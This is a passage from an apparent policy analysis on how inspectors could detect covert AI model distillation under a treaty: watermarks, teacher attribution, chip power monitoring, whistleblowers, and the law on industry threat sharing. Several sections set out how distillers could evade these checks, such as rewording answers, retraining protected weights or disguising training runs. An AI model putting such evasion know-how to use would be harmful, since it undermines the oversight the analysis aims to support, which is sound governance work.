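The ability of the best uncovered teacher can therefore rise with each release but never fall. In the invented example with five hosts, recruiting D would have added nothing to the protected margin if D had already published its weights, because distillers could have kept using their copies. Providers can also start offering a released model very quickly. Willison found that seven were already selling access to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter on 27 July, as its weights came out.

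### Weights designed to resist distillation

Developers might make a release less harmful by building resistance to distillation into the weights. Most existing defences instead act while a host is answering queries. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher picks each token, so that its answers stay useful to customers but teach a student badly. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) uses written instructions. One is never to backtrack in reasoning, and another is to discuss an unrelated subject, such as cookery or music theory, before solving the problem. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave out either defence.

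*RAPID* (2026) comes closer for models that generate images. It builds the protection into image generation, so a distiller who collects finished images cannot avoid it. But its developers do not claim that it works against someone who can read the model's internal signals, and anyone with the weights can do that.

Zhan and colleagues changed the weights of two open-weight teacher models directly, by training them further with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the teachers for correct answers, for staying close to their original behaviour and for writing text to which a much smaller model assigns low probability. The teachers kept their abilities, but students that learned from them got much worse. The table gives the results on BigMath level 4, a set of maths problems.

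| | Gemma models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher before protection | 63.9% | 62.5% |
| Teacher after protection | 64.9% | 65.1% |
| Student before distillation | 41.3% | 52.6% |
| Student of the ordinary teacher | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| Student of the protected teacher | 16.5% | 21.5% |

The harmed students often reached the right answer, then checked it unnecessarily and changed it to a wrong one. The protection also affected other subjects. Even when Zhan and colleagues protected the Gemma teacher using only maths problems, its student's score on common-sense questions fell from 68.9% to 8.8%. Distillation can also fail without any defence, as in the Qwen results, where the ordinary teacher's student also got slightly worse at maths.

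Despite these results, a determined state could probably get round the protection, because it holds the weights and can retrain the teacher before using it. Zhan and colleagues also supply a method. When they reversed the sign of one term in their formula, they produced a teacher that was unusually easy to learn from, and its Qwen student scored 61.5%. Their main experiments distil straight from the protected teacher, so they do not show how well the protection would survive retraining.

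Other safeguards have a discouraging record. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed protections built into open-weight models. Resistance to distillation might be harder to remove because it affects all of the model's writing, but that needs testing. The protected teachers were also small, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, and protecting a teacher generally takes more computing than distilling a student.

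Another approach is to publish the weights in a disguised form that people can run but not easily copy or modify. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that an attacker could extract the hidden parameters from TaylorMLP, a prominent scheme of this kind. Even a secure scheme would not stop anyone from training a student model on the released model's answers.

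Developers of open-weight models also have little commercial reason to adopt such protection, since many of their users want to build smaller models from the large ones. A treaty requirement would affect only future releases. The existing Kimi, Mistral and Qwen models would remain available without protection, so a distiller would have to overcome the protection only when a protected model was a clearly better teacher.

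## What inspectors can still see when the teacher is not monitored

A state that distils from an unmonitored provider, or from its own copy of an open-weight model, leaves no query log that inspectors can read. But it still has to collect training data, run the training on chips, find people to do the work and store the finished student model, and each of these can provide evidence.

| Evidence | Unmonitored provider | Offline distillation | Main condition |
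|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and data | Yes | Yes | The run is large enough to report |
| Likeness to a teacher | Yes | Yes | Inspectors can query the student and the teacher |
| Watermark | If the provider adds one and helps with the test | Rarely | The state has not reworded the answers |
| Chip use | Training only | Text generation and training | The chips are in a declared facility |
| Documents and people | Yes | Yes | Somebody publishes or talks |

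### Training code and data

The training data is the most direct evidence. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state to report all the training code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP before the run starts. The treaty's technical staff would get supervised access to the data and could refuse the run if that access was inadequate. They could also ask for saved copies of the model, including the finished one.

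Inspectors could search the training data for machine-written answers. On-policy distillation may leave no stored teacher answers, because the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, so inspectors could also check whether the training code loads a second model.

Machine-written text would not prove a violation, since NVIDIA and many other developers train on it openly. An inspector would need to know which model wrote each part of the data, when, and who hosted that model. The draft does not require this information, but it lets the staff request any additional documents. If those documents name a monitored provider, the staff could check them against the provider's logs. If they name an open-weight teacher, the staff could download the model and calculate how likely it was to write the text. If they name an unmonitored provider, the staff would have little to check them against.

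The draft does not require states to report training runs below the threshold, and it explicitly allows these runs without oversight. Training the student in the offline example took less than a tenth of 10^22 FLOP. A state could also distil a small student without reporting it, then start a larger, declared run from that student. The data for the declared run might contain no teacher answers, so inspectors would have to ask where the starting model came from.

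### Identifying a student's teacher

Three studies try to identify a student model's teacher from the finished student. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that the student assigns to text. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses only the student's writing style. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces of a watermark that the teacher's provider hid in the teacher's answers. One member of Rawat's team works at OpenAI and Chang's team works at Meta, so both teams have ties to companies whose models others may want to copy.

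| | Rawat and colleagues | Jang and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from the student | Token probabilities, plus an earlier version of the model | Text | Text |
| Needed from the teacher | Text, including reasoning | Text | Text generated with the watermark key and with false keys |
| Students tested | 19 | 19 in maths, 19 in conversation | 1,200 for each watermark setting |
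| Students caught | 13 | 18 in maths, 15 in conversation | 79% at the easiest setting, 45% at the hardest |
| False alarms | None, or 5 of 19 if the teacher was new to the test | None | 0.1%, by design |

Rawat and colleagues collect answers from each possible teacher and measure how much lower the average loss per token on those answers is for the student than for its earlier version. A lower loss means the model assigns the text a higher probability. Suppose the loss falls from 1.2 to 0.9 on one teacher's answers and from 1.2 to 1.1 on another's. The first teacher scores 0.3 and the second 0.1, and the gap of 0.2 is the evidence that the student learned from the first.

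When one of the candidates was certain to be the teacher, the test picked the right one for all 19 students that the researchers trained and for seven public models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder, because the gap has to exceed a threshold and its usual size differs between teachers. The test detected all twelve students of two reasoning models but only one of seven students of Llama 3.3, which does not write out its reasoning in the same way.

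Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem, because the test no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any model when the researchers used only R1's final answers. The test therefore works better for open-weight teachers, whose reasoning anyone can generate in full, than for closed models that return summaries. A state could also undermine the comparison by handing over an "earlier version" of its model that had already learned from the teacher. When Jang and colleagues tried this on maths questions, the test identified R1 as the teacher for only three of twelve models that had learned from it.

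Jang and colleagues' own program, SCOUT, needs no earlier version. It replaces each word with its grammatical category, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five categories. It uses these counts to build a profile of each candidate teacher, leaving out patterns that all candidates share. It then checks whether the student is unusually close to one candidate, compared with how close the candidates are to each other. If no candidate stands out, SCOUT can return no match.

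SCOUT correctly named R1 as the source of all twelve distilled models after other groups had trained them further, ten of them without any more R1 answers. In this part of the study it had to choose one of ten candidates, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would wrongly flag a model that had not been distilled. It did not name R1 as the source of the two Qwen models that DeepSeek had started from, which was correct.

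None of these students came from a developer trying to evade SCOUT. Jang and colleagues found that enough further training on other text can hide the original teacher, and they warn that a negative result does not show that a developer never used a given teacher.

Inspectors can buy access to an unmonitored provider's model or download an open-weight one, so both tests can cover either route. But they may be unable to get access to the student. A company that sells its student has to let customers query it, but a state can keep its student secret. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, and a secret project would guard its student's weights even more closely than query access.

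### Watermarks that pass into a student

A watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices. Where several words would do equally well, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice, which would otherwise be random. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check for it in a long enough text. A student model trained on watermarked answers can pick up a faint version of the pattern.

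Chang and colleagues look for it with a small separate model. They calculate how training on the student's answers would change this model's parameters, then do the same for teacher answers generated with the real key and with each of 999 false keys. After removing the changes that ordinary models' answers also cause, they rank the keys by how closely their changes match the student's. A student that wasn't trained on the teacher's answers has a one in 1,000 chance of matching the real key best.

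The provider would have to cooperate. In the experiments, the teacher answered 512 questions with each of the 1,000 keys, about 512,000 answers in all. It needs to do this only once for each subject. An indifferent provider outside the treaty might agree if someone paid, but a provider under government orders could switch the watermark off for a favoured customer.

Many providers outside the treaty may soon use watermarks anyway. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the EU has required providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content since 2 August, and that about 190 organisations have signed a code of practice on doing so. A company in a non-party state that wants European customers would have to comply even if it monitors no queries. Anthropic also explains that code carries less of the watermark than ordinary prose, because it leaves fewer free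 choices, and that a complete rewrite removes the watermark. A distiller could therefore have its own model reword every answer before training on it.

Inspectors also have to guess which skill the state copied. Chang and colleagues tested 100 student models that had learned maths, using the easiest watermark setting and a 1% false-alarm rate. They caught every model when they used questions from the same maths collection, 74% with another maths collection, 5% with programming questions, and 1% with ordinary chat, which is no better than chance.

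Distillers can also make detection harder by mixing in other training data. At the hardest setting, the test did no better than chance when at most a tenth of the training examples carried the watermark, but it caught over 90% of students when three-quarters of the examples carried it. The watermark was still detectable after distillation was followed by reinforcement learning, but further training on ordinary reasoning examples reduced detection to chance, even at the easiest setting.

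Inspectors with more access could do better. A different test that uses the student's weights and the original teacher answers still caught 82% of those retrained students. *TextSeal* (2026) found that three kinds of watermark reliably show up in students when the tester has this access. The MIRI draft would give inspectors this access for reportable runs, but most distillation runs would be too small to report.

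An ordinary watermark does not work against offline distillation, because whoever runs the weights can leave it out. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a way to build a watermark into the weights of models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Its test flagged 79% and 81% of texts by students of two watermarked teachers, and 1.3% to 1.4% of texts by students of the same teachers without the watermark. A state with the weights could try to remove the watermark through further training before distilling, and models already published do not have it.

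### Why an innocent model can resemble a teacher

People post chatbots' answers on forums, in code repositories and on web pages, so a developer who collects text from the public web collects these answers too. Someone who trains on a published dataset such as NVIDIA's could also end up with a model that writes like DeepSeek's without querying or downloading a DeepSeek model.

A positive result can correctly identify the teacher without showing how the developer got the answers. Anthropic's watermark, for example, contains no information about which customer received a text. The developer may also have collected the answers before the treaty began.

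Models that share a teacher or an ancestor also resemble each other. SCOUT became much less accurate when its list of candidates included closely related models. Rawat and colleagues had trouble finding models for comparison that had not been distilled, because so many leading models may have learned from one another.

One of their experiments shows how this can mislead. OpenAI's o1 uses unusual characters more often than most models, and four students trained on its answers did too. Three of Google's Gemma 3 models also showed the pattern to a lesser degree, although the researchers had chosen them to represent models not trained on o1. The effect was statistically significant by the usual test in all three. Rawat and colleagues could still separate the two groups by the size of the effect, which was at least 0.057 for the students and at most 0.037 for the Gemma models, but that difference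 is small for evidence used to accuse a state.

The watermark test is safer in this respect because any one model's text would make up only a small share of a typical web collection, probably well below the level at which Chang and colleagues' test starts to work.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when inspectors test many models. Suppose they test 1,000, of which ten are students that learned from a watermarked teacher. In the hardest setting, the test catches 65% of students at a 1% false-alarm rate, so inspectors would flag six or seven students and about ten models that did not learn from the teacher. At a 0.1% rate, they would flag four or five students and about one other model. A treaty body could reasonably treat a positive result as grounds for demanding training records, but not as proof of a violation.

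### What chip monitoring would show

In a declared data centre, inspectors could look for the training itself. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second samples. Their software distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were new to it. The step in which training updates a model's parameters was especially easy to recognise.

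They then tried four ways of disguising training as the running of a model. For three of the four, an improved detector caught at least 99% of the training, even though it had not seen the disguise it was tested on. The fourth disguise matters more than the 3% error rate, because scattered errors would average out over the roughly 34,600 five-second periods on each chip in a two-day training run, while a disguise that works could hide the entire run.

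Measuring the power use of a whole building would be cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a facility that should only be running models and looks for the regular rhythm that training adds to its power use. But the building's electrical equipment can suppress a narrow band of frequencies, and the signal disappears if the rhythm falls in that band. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) considers a state that hides training inside a declared service for users.

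When both steps of offline distillation happen in a monitored facility, inspectors might see days of heavy text generation with little traffic from outside users, followed by a short training run. If the teacher belongs to a provider outside the treaty, the generation happens on that provider's chips and inspectors see only the training. On-policy distillation alternates between generating and training, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, so inspectors may not be able to tell the two apart by power use.

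Inspectors could learn more by rerunning declared jobs, which the MIRI draft allows. The state would have to hand over the prompts, and millions of exam-style questions would look very different from the prompts a normal service receives. But generating training data is legal under the draft, so inspectors could only ask what the answers were for.

The size of a job is a poor guide for inspectors. Scher and Thiergart doubt that they could use it, because a state that controls all the chips can split a large job into small, innocent-looking ones. Sixteen H100s could do the whole job in days, and they would not have to be in a declared facility.

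### Papers, patents and job advertisements

Published documents can reveal more than any of these tests. A Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published in November drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures and recruitment notices. Many of them described distillation openly. In a paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material and used it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents in order to train a smaller model to write such plans.

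These papers name the teacher, the student and the skill, while SCOUT could at best infer some of these details. The documents also showed that Chinese companies were developing software to automate distillation and that specialist workers were preparing the training material. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

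A document search works whether the teacher is closed or open-weight, and a treaty body could repeat it regularly. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already systematically collects and analyses published scientific literature, and the same practice could cover AI research.

The search can be slow. Reuters reported on the Alibaba paper about nineteen months after its date, enough time to train several more models. The number of documents is also a poor measure of how important the models they describe are, since many papers report small experiments.

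The larger weakness is that these authors had no reason to hide their distillation, because it is not illegal and the Chinese government encourages it. If a treaty banned it, researchers would probably stop describing it in print. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects open sources to work against rule-breakers who are not hiding, and Baker and colleagues treat open sources only as a supplement to stronger methods.

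### Finding a secret project through people

A secret state project would publish no papers and file no public patents. It could reassign staff instead of advertising jobs, and it would not have to sell the student model or let outsiders test it. Distillation needs far fewer people and chips than training a frontier model. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project with many researchers, but they are less confident about projects with only a few researchers and common hardware.

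The number of people on a project matters because any of them might report it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is 99% for a project of 500 people but under 10% for a team of ten. The real figure for a small team may be lower, since a government can choose its most loyal staff. The MIRI draft includes anonymous reporting channels, a ban on retaliation, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families to make reporting more likely.

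Intelligence agencies could also intercept communications, look for payments for rented chips, or run sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project and chip owners willing to rent or sell to one. Under the draft, credible information could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

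A state that accepted an inspection would have 24 hours to grant access. Inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but they could not stop someone inside from deleting files. A 32-billion-parameter student model takes up about 64 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the project could already have stored a copy elsewhere on a memory stick.

A whistleblower might need to smuggle out only a hundred of a secret student's answers, along with the questions, rather than the model itself. SCOUT needed no more than 100 answers to identify R1 as the source of all twelve models, and with only five it was right for about eleven of them on average. Inspectors could put the smuggled questions to every teacher they suspected, but not to one that a government laboratory had never released.

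## What providers share with each other now, and what the law allows

A distiller that spreads its queries over several companies' models leaves each company with only part of the evidence. US agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, so a warning from one provider could help several others. Suppose a campaign runs at three providers and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing its own part. Without warnings, each provider misses the campaign 70% of the time. If any provider that notices it warns the other two, the campaign goes undetected only when all three miss it, which happens about 34% of the time (0.7^3). The real gain would probably be smaller, because a disguise that fools one monitor is likely to fool the others too.

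### The Frontier Model Forum

American providers' main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes these categories. The published categories do not mention distillation, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

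| Category | The forum's examples | What might fit from a distillation campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), poisoned training data | Prompts that make a model reveal its hidden reasoning |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces | Accounts, network addresses and resellers |
| Capabilities of concern | Biological weapons, hacking, autonomy | The dangerous skills a distiller was trying to copy |

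Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes related to safety and security, one of which is improving systems that detect misuse. The forum says it has built legal and technical systems for confidential exchange, but describes them only in general terms.

Little is public about the results of this sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either research or an attack. In May the forum added that sharing had led to concrete security improvements. It gave no figures for warnings sent, accounts closed or campaigns found, so outsiders cannot tell how much the sharing helps against distillation.

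Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, described less cooperation to Congress. He said members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Both accounts could be right if the companies exchange signs of distillation but do not plan a joint response. Meserole's is the better evidence because he spoke on the record, but he was also asking for clearer law, which gave him a reason to stress the obstacles.

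The Frontier Model Forum has published one paper on the subject, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which describes several ways to extract a model's reasoning. A distiller can ask the model to show its steps, to criticise and improve someone else's steps, or to grade an answer and explain the grade. All of these requests also have innocent uses, so a provider that receives only a description of the method would struggle to identify the distillers among its customers. It would also need information about accounts.

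### Who is outside the forum

The forum's members include the three companies with the highest-scoring models and the three large American cloud companies that resell other developers' models. That is close to the coverage a treaty would need if it required monitoring only for models that score above 50 on the Intelligence Index. But Just Security reports that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member. SpaceXAI develops Grok, one of the models that the US agencies say Chinese companies distilled.

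Mistral, every Chinese developer and the aggregators are also not members. In February the forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on that expansion and exploring what it could share with governments.

### What a useful warning would contain

Just Security cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which lists information that could help against distillation: account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies that hash the same prompt get the same code, but changing one word changes the code completely.

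| Information | What the recipient could do with it | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural patterns | Adjust its own monitor | Possible export controls on technical details |
| Hashed prompts | Find customers who asked exactly the same question | Few, unless it links them to people |
| Network addresses | Look for related accounts | European privacy law often treats them as personal data |
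| Names, emails and payment details | Search its customer list | Privacy law, and limits on sending data to rival states |
| A proposal to ban the same customer | Close that customer's other routes | Competition law |

The information that would identify a distiller most reliably is also the hardest to share. A careful distiller would reword its prompts for each provider, so providers could not match the prompts by comparing hashes.

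### Competition law

American competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are wary of competitors exchanging information because doing so can help them fix prices or limit output. Courts judge most cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing how much it harms competition against how much it helps competition, but they condemn a few practices, such as price fixing, without that comparison.

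Sharing a list of network addresses behind fraudulent accounts would probably be legal, because the list contains no prices or sales plans. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that competition law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. A joint response to distillation would be riskier. If several providers agreed not to serve the same reseller, the reseller could sue them for organising a boycott. If they agreed to delay their new models, a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output.

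Just Security reports that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at competitors. In late 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and an official opinion on a specific plan often takes months. The article's writers helped develop a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in showing that the present law is inadequate. But Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests.

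A lawsuit has probably made the companies more cautious. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over an alleged public agreement to "pace the frontier" by slowing development, as Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports. The case is not about sharing threat data, and a win for the users would not make such sharing illegal. But it shows that reassurance from federal agencies does not fully protect the companies, because private parties can also sue.

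Officials are also suspicious of the companies' requests for an exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned their sincerity. The Trump administration called the requests "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials might be more receptive if providers asked separately for permission to exchange threat data, since that would restrict competition much less than a joint slowdown.

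For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked competition experts in November about coordinated slowdowns. They most often answered that Congress should not create an antitrust exemption, but that agency guidance would be useful. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts itself, and it did not publish a count of their answers. If most of them think existing law can handle an agreement to slow down, they presumably think it can also handle providers sharing a list of suspicious accounts.

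### The bill that would protect sharing

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) would create a statutory exemption to protect companies that exchange information or help each other in good faith against certain AI risks, including distillation. Members introduced the bill in both houses of Congress on 23 July, and AIP's legislative tracker lists no later action (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026).

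The bill's main clause on distillation would cover only part of what a treaty needs. It applies to distillation that poses a significant threat to national security and is carried out by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an organisation that one of them owns, controls or directs. The US agencies do not accuse the Chinese government of directing the recent campaigns, so a provider might struggle to show that the clause covers a private company such as Moonshot. Another clause covers systematic querying by anyone, but only if it creates a substantial risk of one of the serious harms the bill lists, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon. A friendly state that secretly distilled a better general-purpose model might fall under neither clause.

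A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The bill allows only an insubstantial part of the activity to have another purpose. That could be hard to prove for a provider that also loses sales when others copy its model. The protection for information sharing does not cover boycotts, so each provider would be safer deciding alone whether to ban a customer.

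The bill would also let companies agree to delay models if they notified the Justice Department beforehand. This provision is close to the exemption most of the Chamber's experts opposed, and it may make the bill harder to pass. A bill limited to sharing threat data would be enough for most monitoring.

### The cybersecurity law and the planned sharing centre

The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange technical signs of cyberattacks. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, says there is no equivalent protection for AI threats. The 2015 law might still cover some of the evidence, such as stolen passwords used to open accounts. But it excludes conduct that violates only consumer terms of service, and a distiller with a paid account in its own name may have done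 nothing else wrong.

That law will also expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that Senator Rand Paul would not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law to 2035 through the annual defence bill. If the law lapses, providers may become more cautious about sharing even ordinary evidence of hacking.

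A different bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports. In July, Maldonado (2026) proposed changes in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy institute memo, also proposes amendments, including some on cooperation between companies.

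The government's planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) might eventually give providers another way to share information. The White House called for it in July 2025. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would finish, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

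Other federal efforts since then have concentrated on cyberattacks. In July the White House announced a group for AI developers and essential services to share software vulnerabilities found by AI (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*). A presidential AI task force met on 12 November and discussed standards for how developers report incidents and share security information. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relies on Reuters, describes no new rule. CISA, which has worked with companies on cyber threats for years, was missing from public discussions of the task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

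Distillation may not need a new centre. Meserole (2026) argues in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* that improving existing channels would be faster than building new ones. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's sharing centre, agrees in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Both run such channels and would benefit from keeping the work, but the slow progress of the AI-ISAC supports their argument.

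### European rules on personal data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affects sharing even between two American companies, because it protects their customers in the EU. An account holder's name, email address or phone number is personal data, and a network address often is too, but a company registration is not.

Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal ground to give personal data to another company. The regulation recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest, which could justify warning other providers about accounts opened with false identities. The provider would have to share no more than necessary and weigh its interest against those of the people affected. A warning about a paying customer whose questions merely look unusual would be harder to justify, particularly if every other provider then refused that customer.

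If the data leaves the EU, the provider also needs an approved way to transfer it.

| Destination | Usual route | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, for companies that have joined it | The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements |
| United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea | The European Commission has accepted their privacy laws as adequate | It can withdraw its acceptance |
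| China | Standard contract terms and an assessment of Chinese law | The sender must show that the data stays protected from excessive state access |

The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the EU-US data transfer framework in September 2025. Sending European data to China is much riskier. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely because the company had not shown that European data was adequately protected when staff in China accessed it. A European provider that sent customer records to a Chinese competitor would also have to show that the data was adequately protected.

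Replacing names with codes does not necessarily stop customer data from being personal data under EU law. In 2025 the EU's highest court accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. But a provider would check the codes against its own customers, so it could identify everyone who matched. Cryptographic matching could still hide the details of customers who did not match.

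A treaty could make sharing easier if the EU turned it into law, because a provider could then rely on a legal duty to monitor and report. The GDPR also permits transfers for important reasons of public interest that EU or national law recognises. Regulators do not want organisations to use that exception for large, routine transfers, so an explicit rule with limits on storage and use would be safer.

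In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services may disclose about their customers' communications, especially to governments. Whether it covers chatbots is unsettled. One exception lets a provider disclose messages to protect its own rights or property. That might cover a company defending its model, but it fits poorly when a provider does not mind being copied and reports a customer only because a treaty requires it.

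### American and Chinese limits on sending data to each other

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has banned or restricted transactions that give China and several other countries access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The rule covers data on more than 100,000 people for most identifiers and more than 10,000 for financial data. Anthropic's February disclosure involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A list of those accounts would fall below the first threshold, but could pass the second if it included payment details and most of the account holders were really American. Many probably were not, because resellers had used false identities. The rule exempts transfers that an international agreement requires or authorises, so a treaty could remove this obstacle.

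Export controls are less predictable. They can cover technical information as well as goods, and a detailed account of how to extract a model's reasoning might help someone copy the model. According to Just Security, the US government put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls for 18 days in 2026. Meserole asked Congress for guidance on what companies may share under both competition and export-control law, and said this would be especially valuable for distillation.

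Chinese law gives the government more control over what data leaves the country. Under rules from 2024, a company can usually export ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without a special procedure. Financial account details count as sensitive, so exporting even a few people's details requires a standard contract or certification, and exporting those of 10,000 people or more requires a government security assessment. Exporting any amount of data that the authorities classify as "important" also requires an assessment.

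China's Data Security Law bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. The law requires the authorities to handle such requests under treaties China has joined, so China could agree to a procedure in advance. Without one, a Chinese provider that answered an American investigator's questions about a customer could break Chinese law.

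Secrecy law would still keep the most revealing cases hidden. If a state laboratory did the distilling, its government could classify the project and its accounts. The United States, for its part, may have identified a Chinese distiller through intelligence that it would not show to China. A treaty could require a government to confirm a customer's identity without explaining how it knew, but the other side would then have to trust it without seeing the evidence.

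### How feasible sharing is for different pairs of providers

| Providers | Sharing descriptions of methods | Sharing account data | Agreeing on a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one country, such as the United States | Happens now | Probably legal, with privacy limits | Risky without a new law |
| In allied countries | Feasible now | Feasible with privacy safeguards | Risky under several competition laws |
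| In rival states | Possible through a treaty body | Not realistic directly | Not realistic |

The best argument that providers in one country can share information comes from cybersecurity, where competing companies routinely exchange signs of attacks through industry centres. Lawyers once had similar fears about competition law there, but the United States issued official guidance in April 2014 and passed a protective law in December 2015. Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee, favoured measures against distillation, such as sharing intelligence about attackers, that also help with other threats. A provider that already belongs to a cyber-sharing group could build on that arrangement.

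The American providers also have a common interest in sharing warnings. When Z.ai found Anthropic's Fable hard to copy, it moved to another American company's model, so a warning from Anthropic could have prepared that company. Some sharing may have happened, since Anthropic says other American companies had seen some of the same actors. Sharing would help less against SenseTime's method of buying users' conversations from data vendors. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, regards such purchases as harder to stop than direct campaigns.

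Even within one country, a warning can reveal a provider's customers or monitoring methods to a competitor. The forum's limits on how members use shared information reduce that risk if members obey them. Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would probably be enough for providers to start sharing account data more widely, but a law would protect them better against private lawsuits.

Allied countries could extend the same arrangement. CISA's work on AI security already includes foreign partners, and CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntary sharing with them. The playbook covers cyber threats, so the partners would have to add distillation. They would also need advice from more than one competition authority. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that in September the EU's competition chief raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies,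 while a senior US official wanted to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

Adding allied developers would bring only a modest benefit at present, because the strongest French model has open weights. Sharing with allied cloud companies and aggregators would be more useful, because they can hide who is using closed American models.

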